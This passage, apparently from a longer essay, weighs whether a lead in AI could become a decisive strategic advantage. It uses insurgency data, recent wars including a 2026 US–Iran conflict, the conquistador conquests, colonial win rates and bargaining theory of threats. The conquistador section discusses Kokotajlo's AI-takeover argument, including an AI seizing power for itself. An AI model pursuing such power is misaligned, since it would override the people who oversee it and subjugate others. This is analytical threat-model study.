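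Lyall and Wilson studied 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 and found that more mechanized armies were more likely to lose. Foreign occupation and outside support for the insurgents also raised the risk of defeat. Mechanization spread at about the same time as nationalism and modern small arms, which makes its separate effect hard to measure, so they also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004, one with many more vehicles than the other. The comparison supported their argument and held the period constant, but the divisions served in different places with different populations.

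Of the four explanations, Sullivan's matters most for judging whether an AI lead could be decisive, because it applies even if the stronger side fights well. A stronger state could in principle fix the problems described by the other three, by caring more, changing its strategy or learning more about the people it is fighting.

### Vietnam and Afghanistan

In 1965 the United States had ten times North Vietnam's population and ten times its armed forces. Counting allies, Arreguín-Toft puts the ratio at 53 to one, even after halving the stronger side's total. American troops usually destroyed the large North Vietnamese and Vietcong units they met. North Vietnam's leaders studied these battles and concluded that their regular units would nearly always lose unless they greatly outnumbered the Americans in the battle. Their troops learned to get so close that American commanders couldn't use artillery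 or aircraft without hitting their own men, and the leadership shifted more of its effort to guerrilla war.

The United States wanted a viable, independent and non-communist South Vietnam. Winning battles could protect that state for a while, but it could not make the South Vietnamese government effective or make the North give up. The bombing campaign of 1965 to 1968, Rolling Thunder, was supposed to hurt the North until it stopped supporting the war in the South. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, reported that the destroyed targets had zero military value. In 1967 he concluded that reaching the North's breaking point, if it had one, would have meant something close to genocide.

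American troops left in 1973. Two years later North Vietnam took Saigon in a conventional invasion with tanks and artillery. Guerrilla war had helped to wear out the Americans, but the North needed a regular army to win, so the war does not clearly show that guerrilla strategy alone can beat a stronger power. The United States also never used all its strength. It did not invade the North, partly for fear of bringing China into the war, and it did not use nuclear weapons.

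The war in Afghanistan shows the difference between aims that force can achieve and aims that depend on other people's choices. In 2001 the United States overthrew the Taliban government in about two months with few troops of its own. It then tried to build an Afghan state that could survive without American soldiers. That depended on the choices of Afghan politicians, officers and villagers, and the United States had not succeeded after twenty years of fighting.

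Steinback and Childs (2023), in *The Deficiency of Disparity*, add that the Taliban could retreat into Pakistan, where the United States was unwilling to finish them off because it had other interests at stake. The Afghan government remained weak despite billions of dollars in equipment and training. It collapsed in a few weeks as the last American troops were leaving, without the Taliban having to win a major battle against American forces.

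### Russia's war in Ukraine

In February 2022, most analysts would have thought Russia's advantages over Ukraine were enough to win. Russia had more people and troops, an economy about nine times the size of Ukraine's, and a much larger air force and navy. It expected to take Kyiv quickly and install a friendlier government, but its army withdrew from around the capital within six weeks.

Steinback and Childs attribute Russia's failure to poor readiness, low morale and obsolete doctrine. They also think Western equipment, training and intelligence gave Ukraine important advantages in quality. The original gap between the two armies therefore overstates Russia's advantage in the war, because Ukraine could draw on the arsenals of much richer countries. Lists of unequal wars often have this problem, because they compare the two armies and leave out their suppliers.

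At the end of 2025, Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine, including Crimea and the other areas it had controlled since 2014, so it has not simply lost the war. But it had not replaced the government in Kyiv or disarmed the country, and Finland and Sweden had joined NATO in response to the invasion. Under Arreguín-Toft's rules, an unfinished war like this would count as a loss for the stronger side.

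Ukraine did much of the damage with cheap weapons. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, describes this in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). In two years Ukraine used missiles and drone boats to sink 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet and damage dozens more. A drone boat costs about $300,000 and can cripple a warship worth hundreds of millions. On land, Scharre reports, drones cause most Russian casualties, and Ukraine makes four million drones a year.

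Cheap drones helped Ukraine stop a stronger army, but they also made it harder for Ukraine to drive that army out. As of June 2026, when Scharre's essay appeared, drones still made it hard for either side to gather enough troops for a large attack.

Two US Air Force officers, in The Hill's *No, AI will not win the next war*, cite Ukraine as a warning against expecting too much of AI. Both sides used AI heavily and neither gained a decisive advantage, as one would expect when both have similar technology. The war is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if only one side had AI, or if one side's AI were far better.

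### The United States and Iran in 2026

The war with Iran is a better test, because the gap in technology was so large. The United States and Israel had stealth aircraft, precision weapons and satellites, and years of strikes, sanctions and sabotage had weakened Iran. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), American planners also used AI to help combine intelligence, prioritize targets and plan groups of strikes. Scharre thinks this was probably the first significant use of large language models in battle.

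Iran had spent decades preparing for such an opponent. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces Iran's drone programme to the war with Iraq in the 1980s, when Iran wanted weapons that didn't depend on foreign suppliers or expensive aircraft. The first prototype, the Mohajer-1, was a surveillance drone that appeared in 1985. Iran later became a leading supplier of armed drones to allied militias and to Russia.

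The fighting lasted from 28 February to 8 April 2026. American forces controlled the air and carried out more than 13,000 strikes. Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Zakaria reports in *Iran and the new arithmetic of war* that the United Arab Emirates alone detected 1,422 drones and 246 missiles in the first eight days. Iranian attacks killed seven American service members and destroyed or damaged at least eight aircraft. One was an E-3, a $300 million surveillance aircraft. Its loss left the United States with only 15. Iranian missiles also hit five refuelling tankers and several ground radars.

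The defence was expensive. Scharre puts the price of an Iranian Shahed drone at $35,000, or $7,000 by some recent estimates, and that of a Patriot interceptor missile at $4 million. At $35,000 each, all 4,400 drones would have cost Iran about $154 million, and using one Patriot against each would have cost $17.6 billion. The defenders had cheaper options against some of the drones. A Merops interceptor costs about $15,000, which is less than a $35,000 drone but more than a $7,000 one.

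Running out of interceptors was a bigger danger than the cost. According to Scharre, the United States used about half of its Patriot missiles and between 50 and 80 per cent of its THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles. Replacing them will take years, and Scharre warns that the shortage leaves American forces vulnerable in Asia and Europe as well as the Middle East.

When Scharre's essay appeared on 23 June, more than two months after the fighting stopped, Iran's government was still in power and still had a stranglehold on the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for oil leaving the Gulf. Scharre concluded that the United States had not achieved its objectives. The introduction to a July interview, Scharre (2026), *The End of American Military Dominance?*, goes further, saying that Iran "appears to have emerged with the advantage". Whether it did depends on what one counts,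 because Iran had suffered far more damage but could still inflict harm that American bombing had failed to stop.

### Does cheap technology level the field?

Scharre concludes from both wars that drones and AI are "leveling the playing field" between the United States and its adversaries. Stealth aircraft and precision weapons were hard to copy, but cheap drones use widely available parts, and AI comes mostly from companies whose methods spread quickly. Scharre argues that what matters is which armed forces learn to use the technology first. Horowitz and Kahn (2026), in *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*, describe the same change as the arrival of "precise mass", the use of many cheap, accurate weapons.

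The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* is more favourable to American technology. It calls the war a showcase for high-tech precision weapons, though one that also exposed serious weaknesses. It also criticises political leaders for thinking too little about how force would achieve their political goals. If that criticism is right, better drones would not have solved the main problem.

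In *Winning Without Technological Advantage*, Tollast and Watling (2026) study how British forces could fight an enemy with better technology. They conclude that a weaker side can do well only while the gap stays below a certain size. They call a larger gap overmatch, meaning that the stronger side should win any direct engagement. They worry most about surveillance and reconnaissance, because most ways of offsetting better weapons depend on keeping the enemy uncertain about where your forces are. The main exception is to have more troops or weapons and accept heavier losses.

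They also recommend working out what an enemy's best system depends on and attacking that. Iran seems to have done this. It could not beat American fighters in the air, but those fighters depend on tankers, radars and early-warning aircraft, many of which are at bases within range of Iranian missiles.

Iran's cheap weapons kept its opponent from dominating it, but the two sides were still far from equal. The opponent hit 13,000 targets, while Iran killed seven of the opponent's soldiers. The weapons did not protect Iran's territory, but they made it costly to attack and let Iran keep threatening its neighbours and their shipping.

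The war is weaker evidence about AI itself. American planners used AI mainly to process information and choose targets faster, and most drones in today's wars still have a human pilot or follow simple instructions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) doubts that the US military can soon put AI into physical autonomous systems on a large scale. The war therefore shows that AI-assisted planning did not turn air superiority into a political victory, but a force with superhuman AI and millions of autonomous weapons would be very different.

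### What a decisive advantage would have to change

Several conditions recur in these defeats. The stronger side usually wanted something that depended on other people's choices. Some of its opponent's forces stayed out of reach in Pakistan, in the jungle or in hidden launch sites. In Vietnam, Afghanistan and Ukraine, outsiders gave the weaker side weapons or refuge. The weaker side also tended to have more at stake, while the stronger one held back part of its strength.

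A country that led in AI could remove some of these conditions fairly easily. If machines did most of its fighting, it would lose few soldiers and its public would have less reason to demand peace, so the other side's stronger commitment would matter less. Good surveillance and translation might also make up for some of the local knowledge that mechanized armies lack, although insurgents could avoid phones and cameras.

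Restraint is partly a choice, so wars in which stronger states held back are a poor guide to what a ruthless state could do. Britain won the war in South Africa after putting Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died. Arreguín-Toft did not expect guerrillas to win against an enemy willing to destroy the population that supports them. But fear of other powers also restrains states, and a state that led in AI could ignore that fear only if it could already defeat those powers or keep them out of the war.

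The leader's first few wars would probably be the hardest, because its opponents could get outside help until it had beaten or frightened off everyone who might provide it.

The need for cooperation and the survival of hidden forces are the hardest obstacles to remove. World domination in Bostrom's sense includes control over matters such as taxation and territory, and great powers have failed most often at aims of this kind. A leader could avoid depending on its subjects if machines could do their work and police them, but no past conqueror had that option. Without such machines, the leader would have to make resistance hopeless, which means finding nearly all of its rivals' weapons before they could use them. If American strikes had destroyed 95 per cent of the 4,400 drones that Iran launched, Iran would still have had 220, probably enough to keep many oil tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz.

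## Conquests across very large technological gaps

Small forces have sometimes conquered societies thousands of times their size, and these conquests are the best historical evidence that a lead can be decisive. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, built an argument on three of them in a 2020 post for the research group AI Impacts:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he took Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec Empire, a city of more than 200,000 people.
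- Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire, which was larger still, with 168 Spanish soldiers in 1532. Spain crushed the last resistance in 1572.
- Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. Between 1506 and 1513 he seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, from opponents who sometimes had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small group can occasionally take over a large region with a tiny share of the world's resources, and with weapons and cunning only somewhat better than its opponents'. It can do this even while fighting its own countrymen, as Cortés did when he had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him because his expedition was illegal. Kokotajlo was writing about an AI that seizes power for itself, but if the argument works, it also applies to a company or state that leads in AI. The argument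 challenges calculations like Paul Christiano's, in which a team has to outproduce the rest of the world to dominate it.

### Allies, weapons, disease and experience

At the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, mostly from peoples who resented Aztec rule. They faced 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The two sides may have been about equal in numbers, and in the twentieth-century battle data, attackers at even numbers won more than half the time. So it isn't very surprising that Cortés's army won, though it is surprising that so few foreigners ended up leading it.

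In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process. The conqueror wins a fight, the victory attracts allies, and the allies help win the next fight. This is one way a small edge can grow into a large one. The campaign data showed no sign of such growth, but armies in the Second World War could rarely recruit the divisions they had beaten.

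The Spaniards survived the first fights because of their weapons. *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (Hoffman 2015) identifies swords, lances, horses and experienced soldiers as Pizarro's greatest advantages. His 167 men (Kokotajlo counts 168) surprised an imperial bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000 and captured the emperor, Atahualpa. Surprise explains much of that victory, but not the defence of Cuzco, where 190 Spaniards and some native allies held out for a year from 1536 against an Inca army of over 100,000.

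Kokotajlo thinks the Spanish lead in technology was modest. Spanish guns took two minutes to reload, and many of the soldiers gave up steel armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. This is fair about how deadly the weapons were, but it understates how many generations of technology separated the two sides. Iron weapons had spread through Europe and Asia more than 2,000 years earlier, but the Aztecs and Incas had no iron weapons, horses or guns. Two of Kokotajlo's three cases therefore involve some of the largest technological gaps in the history of war.

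Disease is the usual alternative explanation. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan at the end of 1520, months before the city fell, and killed the Aztec ruler. An epidemic also killed an Inca emperor and helped start the civil war that was ending when Pizarro arrived, though Hoffman cites doubts that it was smallpox. Hoffman points out that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and that enough Aztec warriors survived to fight a bitter three-month siege. Even if disease had killed nine tenths of the Aztecs, they would still have greatly outnumbered the Spaniards. But a state that loses that many people also loses officials, commanders and harvests, so headcounts understate the damage. Disease probably mattered more afterwards, when it left the native population too small to drive the Spanish out.

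Kokotajlo attributes the conquests to both weapons and political skill, and doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. The Spanish had decades of practice at conquering unfamiliar peoples, and over half of Pizarro's men had probably fought Native Americans before. Atahualpa, who had never encountered a European army, agreed to meet Pizarro.

The Spanish also benefited because both empires were centralised, so whoever held the emperor could give orders to everyone else. The Mapuche of southern Chile had no emperor for the Spanish to seize. They killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and kept most of their land for another three centuries.

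Kokotajlo denies having picked three lucky cases out of many failures, pointing out that the Aztecs and Incas had the two largest empires in the Americas and both fell. That is a good reply, but other expeditions did fail. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that came to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513 and so never closed the Red Sea to his rivals' trade. The three conquests show that a small, better-armed force can win when its target is divided and does not understand what it is facing. They are weaker evidence about rivals who have watched the leader for years and have AI almost as good. Potential allies would also know that the Spanish later betrayed and ruled Cortés's allies.

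### Did Europe have better armies?

Albuquerque's conquests matter most to this argument because disease and civil war played no part in them and his opponents had gunpowder. Historians disagree about what these conquests show.

Hoffman argues that Europeans were better at gunpowder warfare. The Portuguese took Malacca, a rich port on the strait between India and China, although its defenders outnumbered them nearly twenty to one. The European-style fortress they then built there withstood a siege in 1568 by a force ten times as large as their own. Europeans controlled 35 per cent of the world's land by 1800, before most of Europe had industrialised, and 84 per cent by 1914.

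Hoffman's *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* traces this superiority to a "tournament" among European rulers, who fought constantly for prizes that went to the winner. In Hoffman's model, armies improve their gunpowder weapons by using them. Vollrath's *Dumb Luck in Historical Development* summarises the model's four conditions for fast progress: wars are frequent, rulers spend heavily on them, they focus on gunpowder, and they can easily copy each other's improvements. China often fought nomads on horseback, against whom early guns were of little use. Only western Europe met all four conditions continuously from 1400 on, according to the account of Hoffman's book in Insight Turkey.

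Sharman (2021), in *Empires of the Weak*, argues that Europeans had no general military superiority before the nineteenth century. They expanded by deferring to strong Asian and African states, benefiting from disease in the Americas, and controlling seas that the great land empires cared little about. None of their overseas empires between 1450 and 1750 depended on large professional armies like those that fought in Europe, according to a Times Higher Education review of the book. European traders in Asia and Africa mostly needed the goodwill of local rulers.

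Hoffman and Sharman disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both accept that Europeans were strong at sea, and that they dominated most of the world after the Industrial Revolution. Hoffman's evidence is mainly about how well small European forces fought when outnumbered, while Sharman's is about how little of Asia and Africa Europeans controlled. Both can be right, because a force that fights very well for its size can still be far too small to conquer the Mughal Empire. The 35 per cent also includes Europe, which is 8 per cent of the world's land, and much of the rest was in the Americas and Siberia.

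Both arguments have a weak point. Hoffman defines gunpowder technology to include "everything that made victory more likely", from muskets to training and administration, so almost any European victory counts as a victory for technology. Sharman's argument fits India poorly. StrategyPage objects that the British built a large land empire there in the eighteenth century. At Plassey in 1757, the East India Company's 3,000 soldiers defeated about 50,000, largely because one of the enemy's commanders had secretly agreed not to fight. The Company then used Bengal's taxes to pay an army made up mostly of Indians. This looks a lot like Cortés's method, and it worked with a much smaller lead in weapons, but the Company took about a century to subdue the subcontinent.

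Sharman seems closer to the truth about what a modest lead could achieve before 1800. Europeans with somewhat better ships and guns than their opponents gained ports, tolls and trading rights, but they rarely took control of a large state that had guns, horses and immunity to the same diseases.

### How often colonial powers won

The gap became much wider in the nineteenth century. The Correlates of War project keeps a list of wars that states fought outside their own borders against opponents it does not count as states. The list contains 163 wars since 1816, according to the University of Lille's guide to the *Extra-State War Data (v. 4.0)*. Some were rebellions by colonies, and most of the others were attempts to colonise independent territories.

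*Identifying Cases of Colonial Wars*, an appendix to a study of violence against civilians, combines this list with others and keeps only wars that a European state, a settler state or a great power fought outside Europe. The resulting list has 193 entries, one for each colonial power in each war. The table sorts them by when the war began and how it ended. The sorting is rough because it relies on general historical knowledge rather than the project's own outcome codes.

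| War began | Entries | Colonial power clearly won | Clearly lost | Mixed or unclear | Clear wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1849 | 36 | 25 | 6 | 5 | 69% |
| 1850–1899 | 88 | 72 | 8 | 8 | 82% |
| 1900–1944 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 91% |
| 1945–2003 | 24 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 21% |

Colonial powers won most reliably against people who did not have similar weapons. Spain suffered five of the six early defeats, all in Latin America, against armies with much the same weapons as its own. Excluding Spain's wars there, colonial powers clearly won 25 of the 30 other wars in the first period and lost one, in Afghanistan. In most of the eight defeats between 1850 and 1899, including those by the Boers, the Basotho, the Cubans and the Ethiopians, the winners had many rifles.

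Wars between recognised states show a similar pattern. Small and Singer, in *Patterns in International Warfare, 1816-1965*, found that major powers won 17 of 18 wars when they attacked minor powers, but won three and lost five when they attacked other major powers.

Colonial powers clearly won about nine in ten of the wars that began between 1900 and 1944, but only one in five after 1945, although jets and helicopters had made their armies more advanced than ever. MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, argues that the politics had changed more than the fighting. Nineteenth-century empires had determined governments, local collaborators, little interference from other powers and the freedom to choose which wars to fight. Their successors faced indifferent voters and hostile superpowers, and fewer local people would work for them. Rebels also had better weapons than earlier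 rebels, but weapons did not change enough around 1945 to explain such a sudden drop, which supports MacDonald's argument.

If MacDonald is right, the nineteenth-century win rates overstate what better weapons could do alone. Colonial powers also often chose these wars because they expected to win, which inflates the rates. But the list leaves out places that gave in without much fighting, and including them would raise the rates.

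### Isandlwana, Adwa and Omdurman

Three African battles within twenty years of each other had very different results. The figures are approximate, especially for the African armies.

| | Isandlwana, 1879 | Adwa, 1896 | Omdurman, 1898 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial force | 1,800 British and African troops | 17,000 Italian and Eritrean troops | 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops |
| Its main weapons | Single-shot breech-loading rifles, 2 field guns | Breech-loading rifles, 56 field guns | Magazine rifles, machine guns, artillery, gunboats |
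| Opponents | 20,000 Zulus | 100,000 Ethiopians | 52,000 Sudanese Mahdists |
| Their main weapons | Spears, some old muskets | Breech-loading rifles, 40 field guns | Spears and swords, some older rifles |
| Colonial troops killed | 1,300 | 6,000–7,000 | 48 |
| Opponents killed | At least 1,000 | 4,000–7,000 | 11,000 |
| Gap between the two sides' best rifles or muskets | 30 years or more | 10 years at most | 20–25 years |

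At Omdurman, near Khartoum, the Mahdists charged in daylight across open ground at a waiting army that had machine guns. They lost about 230 men for each one they killed. Under Lanchester's linear law, this makes each Anglo-Egyptian soldier about 230 times as effective as a Mahdist, and under the square law about 400 times. RAND's suggestion that nine to one is about the largest possible edge applies only to sophisticated opponents, and Omdurman shows that the edge can be much larger against less sophisticated ones.

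The Mahdists had done much better fifteen years earlier. In 1883 they destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 that had a British commander, modern rifles and field guns, and they kept its weapons. General Kitchener was more careful in 1898. He had spent more than two years advancing up the Nile and had built a railway across the desert to supply his army.

At Isandlwana, the British had a huge technological lead over men with spears and still lost more than two thirds of the troops in the camp. Their commander, Lord Chelmsford, had not fortified it, and he had taken about half his force to look for the Zulu army, which was hiding a few miles away. The remaining troops stood too far apart to stop a mass attack. Less than six months later, Chelmsford fought the Zulus at Ulundi with 5,000 men in a tight square. About a dozen of his men were killed, and the battle ended the war. As in the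 simulations of 73 Easting, avoiding a few mistakes made the same kind of technology overwhelming instead of nearly useless. At Isandlwana, however, the stronger side made the mistakes, and Britain could recover from them because the Zulus had no way to attack Britain itself.

Adwa is the best example of a weaker state closing the gap before the war. Emperor Menelik of Ethiopia had spent years buying rifles and cannon from Europe, some of them from Italy, and had united most of the country's regional armies behind him. The Italians, outnumbered six to one, attacked in separate columns that could not support each other. Italy's industry was far ahead of Ethiopia's, but this gave its army few advantages in the battle. Italy lost, and recognised Ethiopia's independence later that year.

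### How large a gap, and for how long

These cases suggest that outcomes became one-sided when most of the weaker side's soldiers were at least two generations of weapons behind. In the late nineteenth century, that meant muskets or spears against magazine rifles and machine guns. Two generations took roughly 40 years, judging by the shift from the smoothbore muskets that European armies still used around 1850 to the magazine rifles of about 1890. A gap of one generation, or 10 to 25 years, could be decisive against an army that exposed itself, but a determined buyer could close it. The Coalition's lead over Iraq in 1991 was 20 to 30 years, which falls between the two.

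The 40-year threshold is a rough estimate, and it has to be adjusted for the speed of progress in other periods. Forty years made little difference to a soldier's weapons in 1300. It is better to count generations of weapons than years, and to ask whether the weaker side has any weapon that can reach the stronger side's forces. A nuclear-armed rival of an AI leader would have such a weapon, so it would not be in the Zulus' position unless the leader could first neutralise its missiles.

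Even with a technological lead of two generations or more, colonial powers did not win every war. But a colonial power that lost could usually come back with a larger army, as Britain did in Zululand and Sudan, so its chance of winning eventually was higher than its chance of winning any one war.

The conquerors' lead in weapons and tactics often faded quickly. By 1536, four years after Pizarro's arrival, the Incas had learned enough to wipe out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, although they could not retake Cuzco. Political control lasted much longer. Spain ruled Mexico for 300 years, helped by disease, settlers and local elites who had reasons to cooperate. Portugal held Malacca for 130 years before losing it to the Dutch, another European naval power. Britain controlled Sudan for 58 years after Omdurman. Sharman regards the empires of the late nineteenth century as a fairly brief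 anomaly that ended in lost wars against insurgents.

Sixty years is short by historical standards, but it might be long enough for the holder of an AI lead to make its position permanent. The colonial powers had no technology that could do this. Their rule depended on soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, most of them local, who could withdraw their support.

None of the conquerors dominated its equals, either. Europeans controlled 84 per cent of the world's land in 1914, but it was divided among rival states, and the largest empire, Britain's, had only about a quarter of the world's land. In Hoffman's tournament model, these states copied each other's improvements quickly enough that they all pulled far ahead of the rest of the world but not of each other. Italy used aircraft and poison gas to conquer Ethiopia in 1936, on its second attempt, but lost it five years later after going to war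 with Britain.

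## Threats, nuclear monopoly and the wars that never happened

In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union demanded military bases from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and bases and territory from Finland. The three Baltic states gave in. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union attacked. Of these four disputes, lists of wars therefore include only the Winter War with Finland, in which the far stronger Soviet Union lost perhaps 127,000 soldiers before it won, and leave out the three it won without a fight.

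If very weak states usually give in without fighting, the wars that happen will mostly be between closely matched sides, or ones in which the weaker side has an advantage that outsiders can't see. Win rates from wars would then understate what a lead can achieve, especially for the largest leads, which are the ones that matter for a decisive strategic advantage.

### Why states fight when they could settle

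Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting. If both can foresee the likely result, they could agree to it in advance and avoid those losses. Suppose two players must divide $100. If they can't agree, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 on average to each (0.5 × 100 − 20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

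The general version sets the value of whatever is in dispute at 1. State A wins a war with probability *p*, and the two sides' costs of fighting are *c*_A and *c*_B. A can expect *p* − *c*_A from a war, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *c*_B. If *x* is A's share in a settlement, both sides prefer the settlement to war whenever

*p* − *c*_A < *x* < *p* + *c*_B

Some such settlement always exists, because fighting has a cost for both sides. When A grows stronger, the range of possible settlements moves in A's favour but does not disappear. Power therefore affects the terms of peace but need not affect how often wars happen. If A's chance of winning the $100 rises to 95 per cent, B can expect to win only $5 by fighting, at a cost of $20. B would lose $15 on average, so it would be better off handing over the whole sum. This is the theoretical case that a leader could dominate its rivals by threats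 alone.

However, the costs of war in this model are relative to the value of the stakes. A war may harm a country far more than losing a disputed island would, but less than losing its independence would. A demand for complete submission therefore gives even a very weak state more reason to fight than a demand for an island does.

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders still go to war. One is private information. Each side knows more than the other about its own army and determination, and has a reason to exaggerate both. If both players in the example were sure of winning, each would expect $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 could satisfy both. Leaders can't always settle such disagreements by talking. Before the war of 1904, Japan could not prove to Russia how good its forces were, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

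The other reason is that nobody can make a state keep its promises. Suppose a rival has an even chance of winning a war today but will have no chance next year. Even if the leader promises not to exploit its future strength, the rival does better by fighting now, unless its losses from the war would exceed half the value of what is at stake. A growing lead can therefore cause a war before the lead is large enough to make resistance hopeless. Fearon adds that a large advantage from striking first makes settlements harder to keep, since each side is tempted to attack no matter how they divide the stakes.

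### How the missing cases distort a win rate

The following numbers are invented. They describe 100 disputes in which one side has a small lead and 100 in which it has a large one.

| | Small lead | Large lead |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger side's average chance of winning if all 100 disputes led to war | 60% | 95% |
| Disputes in which the weaker side gives in | 50 | 90 |
| Disputes that lead to war | 50 | 10 |
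| Wars that the stronger side wins | 30 | 7 |
| Stronger side's win rate in the recorded wars | 60% | 70% |
| Disputes in which the stronger side gets its way | 80 | 97 |

The ten very weak states that fight are unusual. They may have mountains, a secret ally or an exceptionally loyal army. The stronger side therefore wins only seven of these ten wars, although it would have won 95 if all 100 states had fought. A researcher who looked only at the wars would conclude that a large lead raises the chance of success from 60 to 70 per cent. Across all the disputes, a large lead cuts the stronger side's failures from 20 to 3.

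A state that has to overcome four rivals has a 24 per cent chance of beating them all if its success rate against each is 70 per cent, and an 89 per cent chance if that rate is 97 per cent.

Selection can even reverse a relationship. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) describes a dispute about how often states succeed in protecting another country by threatening its attacker. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 34 successes in 58 crises. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same cases, kept only ten, and found at most two successes. They discarded many of the others because the threats did not seem serious enough to test the theory.

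Fearon argues that this made the low success rate almost inevitable. A state that expects the defender to fight will start a crisis only if it wants the prize enough to risk war, and such a state is hard to stop. Credible commitments prevent many crises from starting, but among the crises that do happen, the most credible threats can therefore fail most often. In *Signaling Versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, Fearon (1994) similarly derives that the more a defender visibly has at stake before a crisis, the more often its threats should fail once the crisis begins.

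### What happens when strong states make threats

Data on threats include some of the missing cases, because they cover targets that gave in as well as targets that fought. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 episodes in which a state demanded that another state make a material change, such as withdrawing from a territory, and threatened force if it refused. The threat had to come before any war began. Targets complied in full in 87 episodes, or 41 per cent.

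| Challenger | Threats | Target complied in full |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more than the target on its armed forces | 163 | 36% |
| Did not spend more | 47 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |

The rows for stronger challengers have the lower rates, but they should have the higher ones if weaker states usually gave in to much stronger ones. These are simple comparisons without controls, and most challengers threatened weaker states, so the few that threatened a stronger one probably had unusually good reasons to expect success. Still, the comparisons are hard to reconcile with the idea that a big military advantage usually makes fighting unnecessary.

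Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, explains the pattern by arguing that a target that gives in loses more than what the challenger asked for. It also gets a reputation for giving in, which invites further demands. A challenger that understood this could ask for less or offer something in return, but Sechser argues that powerful challengers are more likely to underestimate this reputational loss and so offer too little.

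The Baltic states' experience shows why a target might worry. In June 1940, less than a year after they had accepted Soviet bases, the Soviet Union sent them new ultimatums and occupied all three, then annexed them in August. Finland lost about a tenth of its territory in the Winter War, more than Stalin had demanded, but remained independent. Fearon thinks a small state may rationally fight a war it expects to lose in order to show that it would be hard to subjugate. In *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse*, Sechser (2022) compares Finland with Ukraine, which Russia also invaded after threats had failed.

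Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a successful demand needs both a credible threat of punishment and a credible assurance that the challenger won't punish a target that complies. More power makes the threat more believable but the assurance less so. This is a particular problem for a state that wants to dominate everyone, because it can't honestly give that assurance.

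### Success rates and what the challenger gains

Another explanation for the low success rate of strong challengers is that their strength lets them demand more and accept the risk of a refusal. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* uses a version of Fearon's model in which the challenger does not know whether its target is tough, meaning that the target would suffer less from a war. The invented figures below are percentages of the value in dispute and assume a 30 per cent chance that the target is tough.

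| | Evenly matched challenger | Much stronger challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a war | 50% | 80% |
| Challenger's cost of war | 10 | 5 |
| Target's cost of war if tough | 5 | 10 |
| Target's cost of war if weak | 10 | 20 |
| Safe demand, which any target accepts | 55 | 90 |
| Risky demand, which only a weak target accepts | 60 | 100 |
| Average gain from the safe demand | 55 | 90 |
| Average gain from the risky demand | 54 | 92.5 |

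The evenly matched challenger does best by making the safe demand, so its threats always succeed. The stronger challenger does best by demanding everything, so its threats fail 30 per cent of the time, but it gains 92.5 on average, compared with 55 for the evenly matched one. Sechser also shows that if the challenger might come back with another demand, a weak target has a reason to refuse terms it would otherwise accept, because refusing makes it look tough.

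The political scientist Matthew Kroenig objects on the blog Duck of Minerva that if success rates measured bargaining power, Sechser's data would make military weakness an asset. Another post on the same blog gives an example like the one above, in which strong and weak states succeed equally often but the strong ones demand three times as much. These are good objections to using the table of threats to measure what power is worth. They do not support the expectation that rivals will surrender without a fight, because in the model a strong state that demands too much still has to fight.

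A failed threat also need not mean a failed policy. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, and the Coalition then drove it out. We can combine the threat data with the war data to estimate how often stronger states could get their way by one means or the other. Suppose that the 163 challengers that outspent their targets had fought after every refusal, and had won 80 per cent of those wars. With the 59 that won full compliance, they would have succeeded in about 87 per cent of the disputes:

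(59 + 0.8 × 104) / 163 = 0.87

At that rate, a state would overcome four rivals in a row 58 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent if it had to win four wars. Selection matters, but much less here than in the invented table. The 80 per cent assumption is generous, because many of these challengers had much less than a tenfold advantage and some would not have risked a war.

The true effect could be larger, because the threat data also leave out unspoken demands. Sechser reasonably excluded these because a target might not have understood them. The data therefore miss states that change their policy because they know what a powerful neighbour wants. During the Cold War, for example, Finland avoided offending the Soviet Union without a new ultimatum each time. Nobody knows how common this is.

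On the other hand, the states making the threats mostly demanded much less than domination. Only 23 of the 210 episodes involved a demand to change a leader or government, while 123 involved territory. A state that would give up a border district to avoid a war might not give up its independence.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

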